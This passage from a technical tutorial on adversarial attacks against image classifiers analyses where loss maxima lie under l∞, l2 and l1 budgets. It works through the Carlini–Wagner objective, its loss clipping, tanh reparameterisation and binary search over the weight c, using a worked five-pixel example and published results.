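and the two sides are equal only if δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) for every entry with a non-zero gradient. If any such entry is short of its limit by s, moving it to the limit raises the loss by |g_i|s. The maximum is therefore a corner of the region, where every entry is at +ε or −ε. PGD reaches it quickly. With steps of ε/4 it needs four steps from zero, and at most eight from any starting point.

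The argument still holds with the pixel box. The box shortens the range of some entries, but each entry still has its own range, and the best choice is still one end of it.

The result extends to convex losses. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of points is never above the same weighted average of its values. The relevant corners are the region's extreme points, which are the points that do not lie between two other points of the region. If the region is convex, closed and bounded, every δ in it is a weighted average of extreme points v₁, …, v_n, with positive weights λ_k that add up to 1. For a convex loss this gives

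L(δ) ≤ Σ_k λ_k L(v_k) ≤ max_k L(v_k)

At least one extreme point therefore has the highest loss in the allowed region. Other points may tie with it, for example where the loss is flat.

When the logits are linear in the pixels, both losses from the previous section are convex, because the margin is the largest of several linear functions and untargeted cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. An untargeted attack with either loss on a linear classifier with any number of classes therefore has a solution at an extreme point of the allowed region.

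Targeted cross-entropy is an exception. Raising the log-probability of a target class means maximising a concave function, so the proof does not apply, although many targeted attacks will still use the whole budget. For example, take a one-pixel input x with no box constraint and the logits (x, 1, −x), starting at x = 2, where the first class leads. The second class has its highest probability, 0.58, at x = 0. With a budget of 3, an attack that targets the second class should therefore move x by only 2, which leaves it inside the allowed region. Moving by the full 3, to x = −1, lowers the target's probability to 0.47.

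### Three norms, three kinds of corner

The extreme points differ between norms. The l∞ region is a cube with 2^d vertices, and at each vertex every pixel changes by the full ε. The l1 region has only 2d vertices, each of which changes a single pixel by ε. An l2 ball has no flat faces, so every point on its surface is an extreme point. For l2, we can therefore conclude only that the attack uses the whole budget, and the direction depends on the gradient. In the three-class example, cross-entropy and the margin led to different perturbations, both of length 0.8.

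The five-pixel image from the first section illustrates the three cases. All its pixels are at 0.5, and the true class leads by 2 − w·δ, where w = (3, −2, 1, 1, 1). Each of the first three budgets below is just large enough to bring the lead down to −0.4. All the solutions stay within the pixel box.

| Allowed region | Perturbation with the highest loss | Lead of the true class | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
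| l∞ budget 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| l2 budget 0.6 | (0.45, −0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| l1 budget 0.95 | (0.5, −0.45, 0, 0, 0) | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Pixel box only | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −2 | 1.12 |

If the pixel box is the only constraint, the attack turns the image into (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Every pixel is fully black or white, and the perturbation is more than twice as long as the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary. Without the box, the loss has no maximum, because it keeps rising as a perturbation along w gets longer.

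### How far this carries over to deep networks

Deep networks are neither linear nor convex in the input pixels, so the proof does not apply to them directly. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) explains why the result may still hold approximately. If the loss is replaced with its linear approximation at the current point, its maximum over the l∞ cube is at a vertex. PGD in effect works on a series of these linear problems, updating the gradient each time. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign for long enough reaches its limit.

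Moon and colleagues also ran PGD to convergence with ε = 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most pixel changes were at +ε or −ε. They report a similar result on ImageNet. They then built an attack that searches only the vertices of the allowed region. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, one version of this search reached slightly higher losses than PGD, which suggests that an attack can ignore the interior with little reduction in the loss it reaches.

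A perturbation is on the boundary of the cube if at least one value is at its limit, but it is at a vertex only if every value is. In high dimensions, a uniformly random perturbation is almost on the boundary already. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest random change is almost certain to be above 0.99ε, but the average absolute change is only ε/2. With ε = 8/255, the typical l2 length is about 1.0 for a random start and 1.74 for a vertex. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed an average l2 length of only 0.33 on their undefended CIFAR-10 network, although it minimised l2 directly and the networks differ.

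Doldo and colleagues saw PGD loop on the boundary of the cube but never in its interior, which is evidence about the boundary but not specifically about the corners. They attribute this to most of the cube's volume being close to its boundary. The corner argument suggests a more direct cause, since the loss usually keeps rising until the perturbation reaches a limit.

Findings by Mądry and colleagues show the limits of treating the loss as linear. They found many separate maxima for a single image, at angles close to 90° to each other. A linear loss with no zero gradients would have only one maximum per image, and every successful perturbation would point broadly along the gradient. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the link with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

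Convexity fits the observations somewhat better. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was convex along the straight line between two maxima and highest at the two ends. But a dip between two separate maxima is not very surprising, and we can infer little from it about other directions. Deep networks are probably close enough to linear that most pixels reach their limits, but not so close that the first gradient determines which limit each pixel reaches.

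### Corners of the l1 region inside the pixel box

For l1 the pixel box matters much more. A typical l1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no pixel value can change by more than 1, so the single-pixel vertices of the l1 ball lie far outside the box. Croce and Hein derive the solution for a linear loss with both constraints. The attack moves the pixel with the largest gradient as far as the box allows, then the pixel with the next largest, until the budget runs out, so at most one pixel stops part of the way.

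The l1 solution of the five-pixel example, with its distance of 0.75, follows the same rule. For images with random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculate that the solution changes somewhat more than 2ε entries on average. This is roughly because a random pixel can move by an average of 0.5 in the required direction. With a budget of ε = 12, the solution therefore changes a little over 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

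Earlier l1 versions of PGD projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped to the box, which wastes part of the budget. Suppose a gradient step in the five-pixel example gives the change (3, −2, 1, 1, 1) and the budget is 0.75. Projecting onto the l1 ball gives (0.75, 0, 0, 0, 0), and clipping leaves (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the true class still leads by 0.5. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the box gives (0.5, −0.25, 0, 0, 0), where the classes tie. On two CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein found that the exact projection improved almost every l1 attack they tried.

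The corners are also hard to reach. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses to be on low-dimensional faces of the region, where few pixels change, and gradient steps may need many iterations to get there. Their l1 version of APGD changes 20% of the entries per step at first and far fewer later. A stronger variant takes 30% of its steps with the perturbation limit set to 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε, and the rest with ε. The corners of the ε region lie inside the larger regions, so the attack can approach them from more directions.

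An earlier experiment in *A derivative-free method for structured optimization problems* (2020), which searched the l1 ball without gradients, produced similarly sparse perturbations. All its successful attacks changed fewer than 3% of the entries. The sparsity may come partly from the method, which builds perturbations from the ball's 2d vertices, each of which changes a single pixel.

### When the loss overwhelms the constraint

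PGD can maximise an unbounded loss safely because each projection brings the perturbation back into the region. General-purpose solvers for constrained problems often let the search leave the region and then reduce the violation over time. With these solvers, the scale of the loss matters.

The five-pixel example shows why. Ignore the pixel box, set the l2 budget to 0.6 and consider perturbations of length r along w. The margin is 4r − 2. A solver might minimise

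−μ(4r − 2) + max(r − 0.6, 0)

where the second term is the violation and μ is the weight on the loss. Outside the budget, one more unit of length costs 1 in violation but gains 4μ in loss. If μ is above 1/4, the solver moves outwards forever. It has to reduce μ before it can return to the allowed region.

Liang and colleagues encountered this problem with PWCF, their adaptation of a general solver called PyGRANSO. The solver reduces the weight on the loss when the violation is too large, but with plain cross-entropy or the plain margin it still moved only slowly towards an allowed solution. They therefore capped the margin at 0.01, since any positive margin is a success, and cross-entropy at ln C, since an error is certain above that value. In their example on a CIFAR-10 image, the solver then found an allowed adversarial perturbation within a few iterations.

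In the formula above, a ceiling of 0.01 stops the gain at r = 0.5025. All lengths from there to 0.6 are equally good, and anything longer is worse. The ceiling therefore keeps the solver within the budget and removes the reward for going to the edge of the region. Carlini and Wagner's clipped loss uses the same idea, and their confidence margin κ restores some of the outward push by raising the point where the reward stops.

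Clipping did not fully solve the problem for cross-entropy. The robust accuracies below are for l∞ attacks on two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% |
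| ImageNet-100, ε = 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% |

PWCF came close to APGD with the margin loss but failed almost completely with cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues think this is because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the scale of the margin loss's gradient stays the same, so with cross-entropy the balance between the loss and the constraint violation keeps shifting. Under l2, however, the two solvers were within 0.6 points of each other for both losses.

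### Many solutions within one budget

The corner argument shows where a loss is largest, but an attacker who only needs a wrong label can use many other perturbations. In the five-pixel example with an l1 budget of 1, the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0) gives a lead of −0.5, and (0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives −0.1. Both use the whole budget and change the label. The plain margin loss is higher for the first, which changes only two pixels. If the loss is capped at 0.01, it is the same for both, and which one the solver returns depends on the path it takes.

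Standard budgets are often larger than the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, so an attack can choose among successful perturbations. For 88 CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained network, Liang and colleagues estimated a median minimum l1 distance of 7.29, well below the usual budget of 12.

The ratio of a perturbation's l1 norm to its l2 norm is higher when the perturbation is spread more evenly across its entries. If k entries change by equal amounts and the rest don't change, the ratio is √k. In the experiments, l1 solutions were the sparsest and l∞ solutions the densest. For a given norm and loss, PWCF's solutions varied more in sparsity than APGD's.

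The variety is useful in practice because different attacks succeed on different images. On the ImageNet-100 network with an l2 budget of 4.7, the best single combination of solver and loss left 42.44% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 40.46% when an image counted as broken if any of the four combinations succeeded.

### Do l1 attacks need concentrated changes?

The linear solution under l1 concentrates the budget on a few pixels, but an attack may not need to do so to succeed. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested this by capping the change to any single entry at c. The l1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attack must change at least 64 entries to use the whole budget.

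For a linear loss, the best capped attack still fills the pixels in order of gradient size, but it fills each one only up to the cap before moving to the next. The cap weakens the attack more when the gradients fall off quickly. In the five-pixel example, with an l1 budget of 0.95 and a cap of 0.2, the lowest possible lead is 0.45 instead of −0.4, so the attack fails. An image with thousands of pixels may have many with nearly equal gradients, and then spreading the change weakens the attack only slightly.

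The results suggest that standard networks are closer to the second case. Shirian and colleagues ran three l1 attacks on six combinations of network and dataset. In each of the 18 settings, the tightest cap they found that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success was between 2/255 and 32/255. With these caps, the largest change to any entry fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed entries nearly tripled. The attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, but this is partly because the caps were chosen to keep at least 95%, so the small size of the caps is more informative.

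In two settings the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples in its allowed region. Clipping only the finished perturbation, instead of enforcing the cap at every step of the search, lowered the success rate by up to 88 points. The concentration that attacks needed varied more among adversarially trained networks, so no single cap suits all networks.

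*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) studies how an attack should distribute an l1 budget when the change to each pixel is also limited. The budget allows an average change of 4/255 per entry, and the individual limits average 12/255. The attack rates the importance of each location using the gradient of the true-class logit, computed once on the unaltered image. It then maximises cross-entropy plus a term that rewards changes at locations of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere.

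On ten adversarially trained networks, this raised the attack success rate by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points over the best of three comparison attacks with the same constraints. The comparison attacks put only 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the most important 10% of locations, which is almost an even spread, while the new attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there.

If the loss were linear and the importance map matched its gradient, the best attack would lie at a corner of the allowed region. It would change about a third of the locations to their limits and leave the rest unchanged, so the top 10% of locations would hold about 30% of the total change. The comparison attacks were far from such a corner, probably in part because sign-based steps move every pixel by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. Shirian and Vadaei do not claim to have the strongest l1 attack. An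 adapted version of Croce and Hein's l1-APGD, which directly controls the sparsity of its steps, remained stronger in separate comparisons.

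## The Carlini–Wagner objective: a clipped margin loss plus a perturbation penalty

Unlike a fixed-budget attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the size of the perturbation. It minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and a classification loss, which stops falling once the target class has the highest logit. How well the attack works depends on the weight between the two terms, how the loss is clipped, and whether gradient descent can find the minimum.

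### The l2 objective, term by term

The attack starts from the targeted minimum-norm problem, which asks for the smallest δ that gives class t the highest logit. That condition is awkward for gradient methods, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f that is zero or negative when class t wins and positive otherwise. They then add f to the distance:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ in the pixel box

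The first term is the squared l2 length of the perturbation. The weight c is a positive number that sets how much extra distance the attack accepts for a given drop in the loss. The loss itself is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. It falls as the target's logit catches up and becomes negative when the target's logit is the highest. The outer maximum clips the difference at −κ, so increasing the target's margin beyond κ doesn't lower the loss further. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks, so f is zero as soon as the target's logit equals the largest other logit. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by κ.

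*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) also gives an untargeted version, max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i, −κ), which is the negative of the margin, clipped in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner minimise the sum with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. In their tests, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but needed far more steps. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps on 92% of runs.

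Gradient descent can still end in a poor local minimum, so the attack runs from several starting points. It draws them uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius r is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. When an image has thousands of pixel values, almost all of these points lie in random directions at a distance close to r from the original.

### Three ways to stay inside the pixel box

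Adam does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1 on its own. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce these limits, and each can slow or stall the search.

**Projection** clips every pixel to the box after each step, as PGD does. This can cause problems for optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps. Momentum may keep pushing a pixel past 1 while the clip keeps resetting it to 1, so the optimiser's state no longer matches the actual changes to the image.

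**Clipping inside the objective** leaves the variables unconstrained and gives the network a clipped copy of the image, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). A variable can then drift well above 1, where the network's output no longer depends on it. The gradient of the loss with respect to that variable is zero there, even if a lower value would help. Only the distance term can bring the variable back, and only if the attack computes that term from the unclipped value.

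**A change of variables** makes invalid images impossible. The attack optimises a new variable u_i for each pixel and sets

x_i + δ_i = (tanh(u_i) + 1) / 2

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1 for every real input, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. The full l2 attack then has no constraints left:

minimise over u: ‖(tanh(u) + 1)/2 − x‖₂² + c · f((tanh(u) + 1)/2)

Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that does not get stuck at the extremes, which is true only in the sense that the gradient never becomes exactly zero. If a pixel has value v, its derivative with respect to u is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 at v = 0.01. A plain gradient step multiplies by this factor twice, once in computing the gradient and once when the change in u is converted back into a change in the pixel, so the nearly black pixel moves about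 640 times less than the grey one for the same pixel gradient. Adam's separate step size for each variable should offset much of this difference. A fully black pixel would need u = −∞, which Carlini and Wagner avoid by scaling by a number slightly above 1/2.

They tested the three methods on 1,000 MNIST instances, with a separate search for c each time. With the clipped margin loss, every attack succeeded. The average distortions were:

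| Method | Easiest target class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

These look like squared distances, since the same paper elsewhere gives an average of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST. Clipping inside the objective is clearly the worst of the three. Projection is as good as tanh or slightly better, so the reason to use tanh is convenience, because it works with any optimiser.

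Chen and colleagues found a case where tanh fails. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, adds an l1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ in the pixel box

With β = 0 this is the l2 attack. A larger β should give a smaller l1 distance, usually with a larger l2 distance. With tanh and Adam, however, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average l1 distance on MNIST only from 22.46 to 22.27. Chen and colleagues then replaced tanh with a projected shrinkage step. After each gradient step, it moves every pixel's change towards zero by β, sets changes smaller than β to zero, and clips the result to the box. With this method, the same increase in β lowered the l1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56, while the l2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40. They attribute the small reduction with tanh to the kink in the l1 norm at zero, which gradient steps handle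 inefficiently.

### Solving the five-pixel example

The five-pixel example from the first section has a closed-form solution under this objective. All pixels start at 0.5, and the true class leads by 2 − w·δ, where w = (3, −2, 1, 1, 1) has length 4. For a perturbation of length r, the best direction is along w, which brings the lead down to 2 − 4r. With κ = 0 the attack therefore minimises

r² + c · max(2 − 4r, 0)

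Before the boundary at r = 0.5, increasing r raises the first term at rate 2r and lowers the second at rate 4c. These rates are equal at r = 2c. If c is below 0.25, this point comes before the boundary, so the perturbation has length 2c and the class does not change. With c = 0.1, for example, the length is 0.2 and the true class still leads by 1.2.

At c = 0.25 the solution reaches the boundary at δ = w/8, the smallest perturbation that produces a tie. It stays there for any larger c, even 1,000, because the loss is constant beyond the boundary and a larger perturbation would only increase the sum.

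Squaring the distance changes the result only when c is below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner state their general formula with the plain norm, which in this example gives r + c · max(2 − 4r, 0). The slope of the distance term is then 1 everywhere instead of 2r, so the best perturbation is zero when c is below 0.25 and jumps to the boundary when c is above 0.25.

### What the clip does

Suppose we keep the squared distance but replace the clipped margin loss with targeted cross-entropy. With two classes, the attack minimises

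r² + c · log(1 + e^(2 − 4r))

The loss now pulls outwards with strength 4c(1 − p_t), where p_t is the target's probability. At the boundary p_t is 1/2, so the pull is 2c, which balances the distance term's 2r = 1 only if c = 0.5. With a smaller c, the perturbation doesn't reach the boundary. With c = 0.8, it has length 0.62 and goes past the boundary. At about c = 0.98 the first pixel turns fully white, and from c = 1 + e², about 8.4, the solution is the corner of the pixel box.

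An unclipped margin reaches the corner even sooner, at c = 1. It lands on the boundary only at c = 0.25.

| Weight c | l2 size, clipped margin | l2 size, targeted cross-entropy | l2 size, unclipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

So a distance penalty alone does not keep the perturbation small. If the loss term has a large enough weight, an attack using either unclipped loss ends up in the same place as loss maximisation without a perturbation budget, whereas clipping the loss stops the attack at the decision boundary.

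The gradient of targeted cross-entropy fades as the target's probability rises, but it does not switch off as the clipped margin loss does. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) treats an image as beyond further optimisation once the target's probability is at least 0.9, because the gradient approaches zero there. In a weighted sum, however, c multiplies whatever gradient is left. At p_t = 0.9, the gradient with respect to the target logit is still a tenth of its maximum size, and a tenfold increase in c restores it to full strength.

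All three losses can find the smallest perturbation if c is exactly right, but with the clip, a whole range of c values works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses. One of them, log(1 + e^s) − log 2, where s is the amount by which the target trails, has no clip, and with two classes it equals targeted cross-entropy minus a constant. Its average distortion for random targets with tanh was 3.53, almost the same as the clipped margin's 3.47. The attack searched for a good c on every image, which may be why the clip made little difference.

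Clipping alone is also not enough, since another candidate, max(0.5 − p_t, 0), reaches zero at a target probability of one half but succeeded on only 55% of random targets. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the shape of p_t, which is almost flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. The attack needs a c of about a million on average to make initial progress, and that value is far too large once the gradient has grown.

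They give the same explanation for targeted cross-entropy, which always succeeded but had an average distortion of 4.35. The explanation is less convincing here because cross-entropy takes the logarithm of p_t, so its gradient is close to full strength when the network is confident in another class, as Ozbulak and colleagues also show. Its formula differs from that of the smooth loss with an average distortion of 3.53 only in counting every other class instead of just the strongest, and it isn't obvious why that should make such a difference.

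### Is there always a weight that works?

Carlini and Wagner state without proof that the weighted sum is equivalent to the minimum-norm problem, in the sense that for some c > 0 both have the same optimal solution. Whether this is true depends on the clip and on how the network's logits vary with the input.

A penalty method replaces a condition such as "the lead must not be positive" with a term that is zero when the condition holds and positive when it doesn't. The penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the weighted sum the same solutions as the original problem. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, credits the idea to Eremin and Zangwill and explains why such a penalty needs a kink. The term max(lead, 0) still has a non-zero slope just before the boundary, so a finite weight can outweigh the distance saved by stopping early. The slope of the smooth alternative,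 max(lead, 0)², shrinks to zero there. In the five-pixel example, the squared version gives a length of 8c/(1 + 16c), which is 0.471 for c = 1 and 0.497 for c = 10, and approaches 0.5 as c grows without reaching it.

With κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner loss is a kinked penalty. The unclipped margin isn't a penalty in this sense, because it keeps falling after the condition holds. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise fixed weighted sums that use unclipped terms. In convex problems such a sum can recover the constrained solution if the weight is exactly right, as the unclipped margin did at c = 0.25. In other problems there may be no such weight. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations, so their criticism doesn't apply to the clipped loss.

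A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let t now be the size of the perturbation, from 0 to 2, and let the true class lead by 1 − t⁴. The lead hardly changes at first, then drops quickly and reaches zero at the boundary, t = 1.

Without the clip, the attack minimises t² + c(1 − t⁴). Substituting s = t² gives s + c − cs², which curves downwards, so its minimum over the interval is at one of the two ends. The sum is c at t = 0 and 4 − 15c at t = 2. The solution is therefore t = 0 for c below 1/4 and t = 2 for c above 1/4, and no weight c gives t = 1.

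With the clip, the attack minimises t² + c · max(1 − t⁴, 0). Up to the boundary at t = 1, the curve still bends downwards, so the lowest point is either t = 0, where the sum is c, or t = 1, where it is 1. Beyond the boundary only t² remains, and it rises with t. So for every c above 1, the global minimum is exactly at t = 1.

Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, gives formulas for the smallest weight that works. They compare how much distance the attack saves by stopping at some t < 1 with how much lead remains there. In this example the ratio is

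(1 − t²) / (1 − t⁴) = 1 / (1 + t²)

The ratio approaches 1/2 near the boundary, so t = 1 is at least a local minimum when c > 1/2. The ratio is largest at t = 0, where it equals 1, so t = 1 gives a lower objective than no perturbation only when c > 1.

The equivalence can fail even with the clip. Suppose the lead is (1 − t)³, which also reaches zero at t = 1 but flattens out near that point. Just before the boundary, going further increases the distance but hardly lowers the loss. With c = 100, the best t is about 0.92, where the true class still leads by 0.0005. A larger c moves the solution closer to 1, but no finite c makes it reach 1. A slightly positive κ would solve the problem here, because the lead is steep again past the boundary.

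Carlini and Wagner's claim is therefore true for the clipped loss if every point just short of the boundary has some allowed direction in which the lead falls at or above a fixed rate. This condition is probably mild in practice. Abbasov shows that a condition of this kind makes the penalty exact locally. Dolgopolik proves that on a closed and bounded region, such as the pixel box, a continuous penalty that is exact at every best solution is also exact globally.

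### What gradient descent finds

An objective can have its minimum in the right place without gradient descent ever getting there. In the t⁴ example with the clipped loss, the slope before the boundary is

2t(1 − 2ct²)

The derivative is positive for t between 0 and 1/√(2c), so gradient descent from there moves back towards 0. With c = 2, every start below 0.5 leads back to 0, although the global minimum is at 1. Raising c to 50 shrinks this region but still leaves t < 0.1, and a start at exactly 0 never moves, whatever c is. Random starting points can help, since some may land above 1/√(2c).

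The t⁴ curve is an extreme case. Carlini and Wagner found the target logit to be nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version, so the lead should usually start falling straight away. The target's probability matches the curve better, and the loss built directly on that probability failed in much the same way. More generally, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that penalty methods, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, do not guarantee a solution that satisfies the original condition.

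A very large c causes a different problem. On paper it is harmless in the five-pixel example, where every c from 0.25 upwards has the same solution. But take c = 100 and run projected gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.01:

1. The first step adds (3, −2, 1, 1, 1), and projection turns this into the corner (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).
2. At the corner the loss is clipped, so only the distance term acts. It shrinks the perturbation by 2% per step without changing its direction.
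3. After 35 steps of shrinking, the perturbation crosses back over the boundary and the loss switches on again. The next step returns it to the corner.

The attack repeats this cycle forever. The smallest successful perturbation it finds is about (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with a length of 0.56 instead of 0.5. The first step was so large that it lost the information about which pixels matter most. Carlini and Wagner describe the same effect in networks, where a large c makes the first steps reduce f in the easiest way, regardless of the distance.

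Because the last step may not be the best one, the attack returns the closest successful image from the whole search.

### The l∞ attack and its shrinking threshold

Replacing the l2 term with the l∞ norm gives

minimise ‖δ‖_∞ + c · f(x + δ)

This objective is again exact in the five-pixel example. An l∞ perturbation of size r lowers the lead by at most 8r, so for every c above 1/8, the smallest perturbation that produces a tie, which has r = 0.25, minimizes the objective. But Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they ran gradient descent on this objective.

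The l∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The penalty reduces the change to the first pixel but has no effect on the second, so the loss can push the second further. After the next step, the second pixel has the largest change, so the penalty acts only on it and the change to the first grows again. The optimization can keep alternating between the two pixels and make almost no progress.

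The repair is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The paper's formula omits the absolute value, but without it, darkened pixels would not be penalized. All large changes now shrink at the same time, and changes below τ add no penalty. The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops.

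In the five-pixel example, small gradient steps from zero first move along w and reach the boundary at w/8, where the first pixel has changed by 0.375. The threshold τ has no effect until its tenth reduction, when it drops to 0.349. From then on, the penalty limits the change to the first pixel, so the other pixels have to change more. After 13 reductions τ is 0.254, and a tie is still possible with every change below it. At the next value, 0.229, a tie is impossible because five changes of that size lower the lead by only 1.83. The result is therefore within 2% of the optimum of 0.25. In general, reducing τ by a tenth at a time can leave the result about 11% too large, even if every search succeeds.

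In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues encountered the same weakness of the l∞ norm, which caused each step to update only a handful of pixels. They solve this by limiting each pixel separately. For the minimum-norm problem, they also make the shared limit a variable and minimise it directly, so they need no schedule for reducing it.

### The l0 attack

The l0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner build their l0 attack from repeated runs of the l2 attack. After each run, they estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient of f. They reset the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freeze it there, and run the l2 attack again on the remaining pixels, repeating this until the attack fails. In the five-pixel example, the contributions are proportional to the squared weights, 9, 4, 1, 1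 and 1. The attack freezes the last three pixels one after another and keeps the first two, which is optimal because the first pixel alone cannot change the class. On real networks, the result may not be the smallest possible set. Choosing which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone, without the gradient, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

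## Choosing the weight c by binary search

The smallest weight c that changes the classification differs from image to image. It is 0.25 in the five-pixel example, but for a deep network nobody can calculate it in advance. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore runs several times on each image with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

### The search step by step

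Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the code for the l2 attack, implements the search as follows:

1. Set the lower bound on c to 0, the upper bound to 10¹⁰ and c itself to 0.001.
2. Start from the original image and take 10,000 Adam steps on the weighted sum. After each step, save the image if it is adversarial and closer to the original than any adversarial image so far.
3. If any step in the run produced an adversarial image, lower the upper bound to c. Otherwise raise the lower bound to c.
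4. If no run has succeeded yet, multiply c by 10. Otherwise set c halfway between the two bounds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for nine runs in total, then return the closest adversarial image from all of them.

Each image has its own c and bounds. The code leaves out the random starting points that the paper describes, so every run starts at the original image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that doubles c after each early failure instead of multiplying it by 10.

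The table shows the search on the five-pixel example, starting from c = 0.01. Every run is assumed to find the exact minimum, and a tie counts as a success.

| Run | Weight c | Remaining lead of the true class | Result | Threshold must lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.92 | Failure | above 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Failure | above 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Success | between 0.1 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | Success | between 0.1 and 0.55 |
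| 5 | 0.325 | 0 | Success | between 0.1 and 0.325 |
| 6 | 0.213 | 0.30 | Failure | between 0.213 and 0.325 |
| 7 | 0.269 | 0 | Success | between 0.213 and 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.241 | 0.08 | Failure | between 0.241 and 0.269 |
| 9 | 0.255 | 0 | Success | between 0.241 and 0.255 |

All five successful runs end at the same perturbation, w/8, so the last six runs don't find a smaller one. If gradient descent always found the exact minimum, the attack could use one very large c and skip the search.

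Bisection also assumes that raising c never turns a success into a failure. For exact minima this is true on any network. Let D be the squared length and f the loss, and suppose that δ₁ minimises the sum for c₁ and δ₂ minimises it for a larger c₂. Then

D(δ₁) + c₁ f(δ₁) ≤ D(δ₂) + c₁ f(δ₂)

D(δ₂) + c₂ f(δ₂) ≤ D(δ₁) + c₂ f(δ₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the distances and leaves (c₂ − c₁) f(δ₂) ≤ (c₂ − c₁) f(δ₁), so the loss at the larger weight is no higher. The first line then implies that the distance at the larger weight is no smaller. Both results can fail in practice because the optimizer may stop at a local minimum or run out of steps.

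### How sensitive the attack is to c

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with the clipped margin loss on MNIST for values of c between 0.01 and 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best c, and in 98% it was within 30%. These figures only compare values of c, so they don't measure how far the attack was from the true minimum. In 30% of cases, another c gave a noticeably smaller perturbation, which is a good reason to save the closest image from all runs and not just the one from the final c.

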